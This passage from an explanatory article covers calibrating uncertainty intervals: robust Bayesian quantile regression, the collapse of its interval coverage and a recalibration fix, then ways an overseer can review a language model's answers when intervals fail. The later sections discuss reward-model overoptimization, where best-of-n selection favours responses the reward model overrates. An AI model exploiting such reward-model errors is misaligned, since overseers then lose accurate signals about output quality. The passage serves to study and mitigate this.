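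Correcting the target doesn't necessarily correct the interval's width either. *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Han, Kobayashi and Sugasawa, 2026) handles extreme outliers with a likelihood that gives them little weight but can shift the estimated quantile. To correct this shift, the method replaces the intercept in every posterior draw with a quantile computed from the data after removing outliers. With 500 observations and very large outliers, this reduced the error in the 90% quantile's intercept from 0.17 to 0.01.

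They then prove that the corrected posterior concentrates on the right values, but the coverage of its credible intervals generally tends to zero. The likelihood has an infinitely high peak, which makes the posterior narrow faster than the random error in its center shrinks. The ratio of that error to the posterior's width grows without limit, so widening the intervals by a constant factor would only delay the failure.

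Han and colleagues instead simulate how the estimates would vary between datasets and build intervals from that variation. The table shows average coverage for three slopes in simulations where 10% of observations were outliers. The target correction doesn't change these slopes.

| Observations | Original 95% intervals | Recalibrated intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 95% |
| 250 | 88% | 96% |
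| 500 | 85% | 96% |

At 500 observations, the recalibrated intervals were about 50% longer than the original ones. The original intervals' coverage was still far from zero, but it was falling as the theorem predicts. The researchers haven't proved that their full recalibration procedure has 95% coverage.

### Acting without a reliable interval

An overseer can also stop relying on the interval and use a measured error rate to decide which answers people review. If an audit finds that the interval fails on medical questions, people can review every medical answer, whatever uncertainty the model reports. With the costs in the earlier deferral example, asking the expert is worthwhile when the model's error rate is above 7%. If an audit finds 20 errors in 200 answers, the rate is probably between 7% and 15%, and deferring is very likely worth it. But reviewing 100,000 answers a day at \$3 each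 would cost \$300,000 a day, and reviewers can share the annotators' biases.

Limiting optimization reduces the selection effects that lower coverage, even when nobody knows which responses the reward model overrates. It also gives up real improvements. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and errors, choosing the best of 4 responses instead of the best of 100 would lower the average true reward from 1.77 to 0.73. That is a large loss if the reward model is sound. Limiting optimization is easier to justify when an audit has found failures after selection and nobody yet knows their cause.

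Gathering labels where the policy now acts addresses the error itself. In a similar test in astronomy, Carzon and colleagues trained a model mainly on giant stars, and its 90% credible sets almost never contained the true properties of Sun-like stars. They then applied FreB using labels they had held back, as if from a follow-up survey, which restored 90% coverage but made the sets larger.

For a language model, the overseer would sample the policy's highest-scoring responses, have people judge them, retrain the reward model and repeat. If the original target was wrong, the judges must be better than the original annotators. Each round of training also changes the policy, so the labels soon go out of date. This procedure is still probably the best use of a limited labeling budget when the policy is under heavy optimization. Widening, FreB and conformal prediction all need labeled cases that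 match the policy's current behavior, so an overseer who repaired the intervals with them would have to collect many of the same labels.
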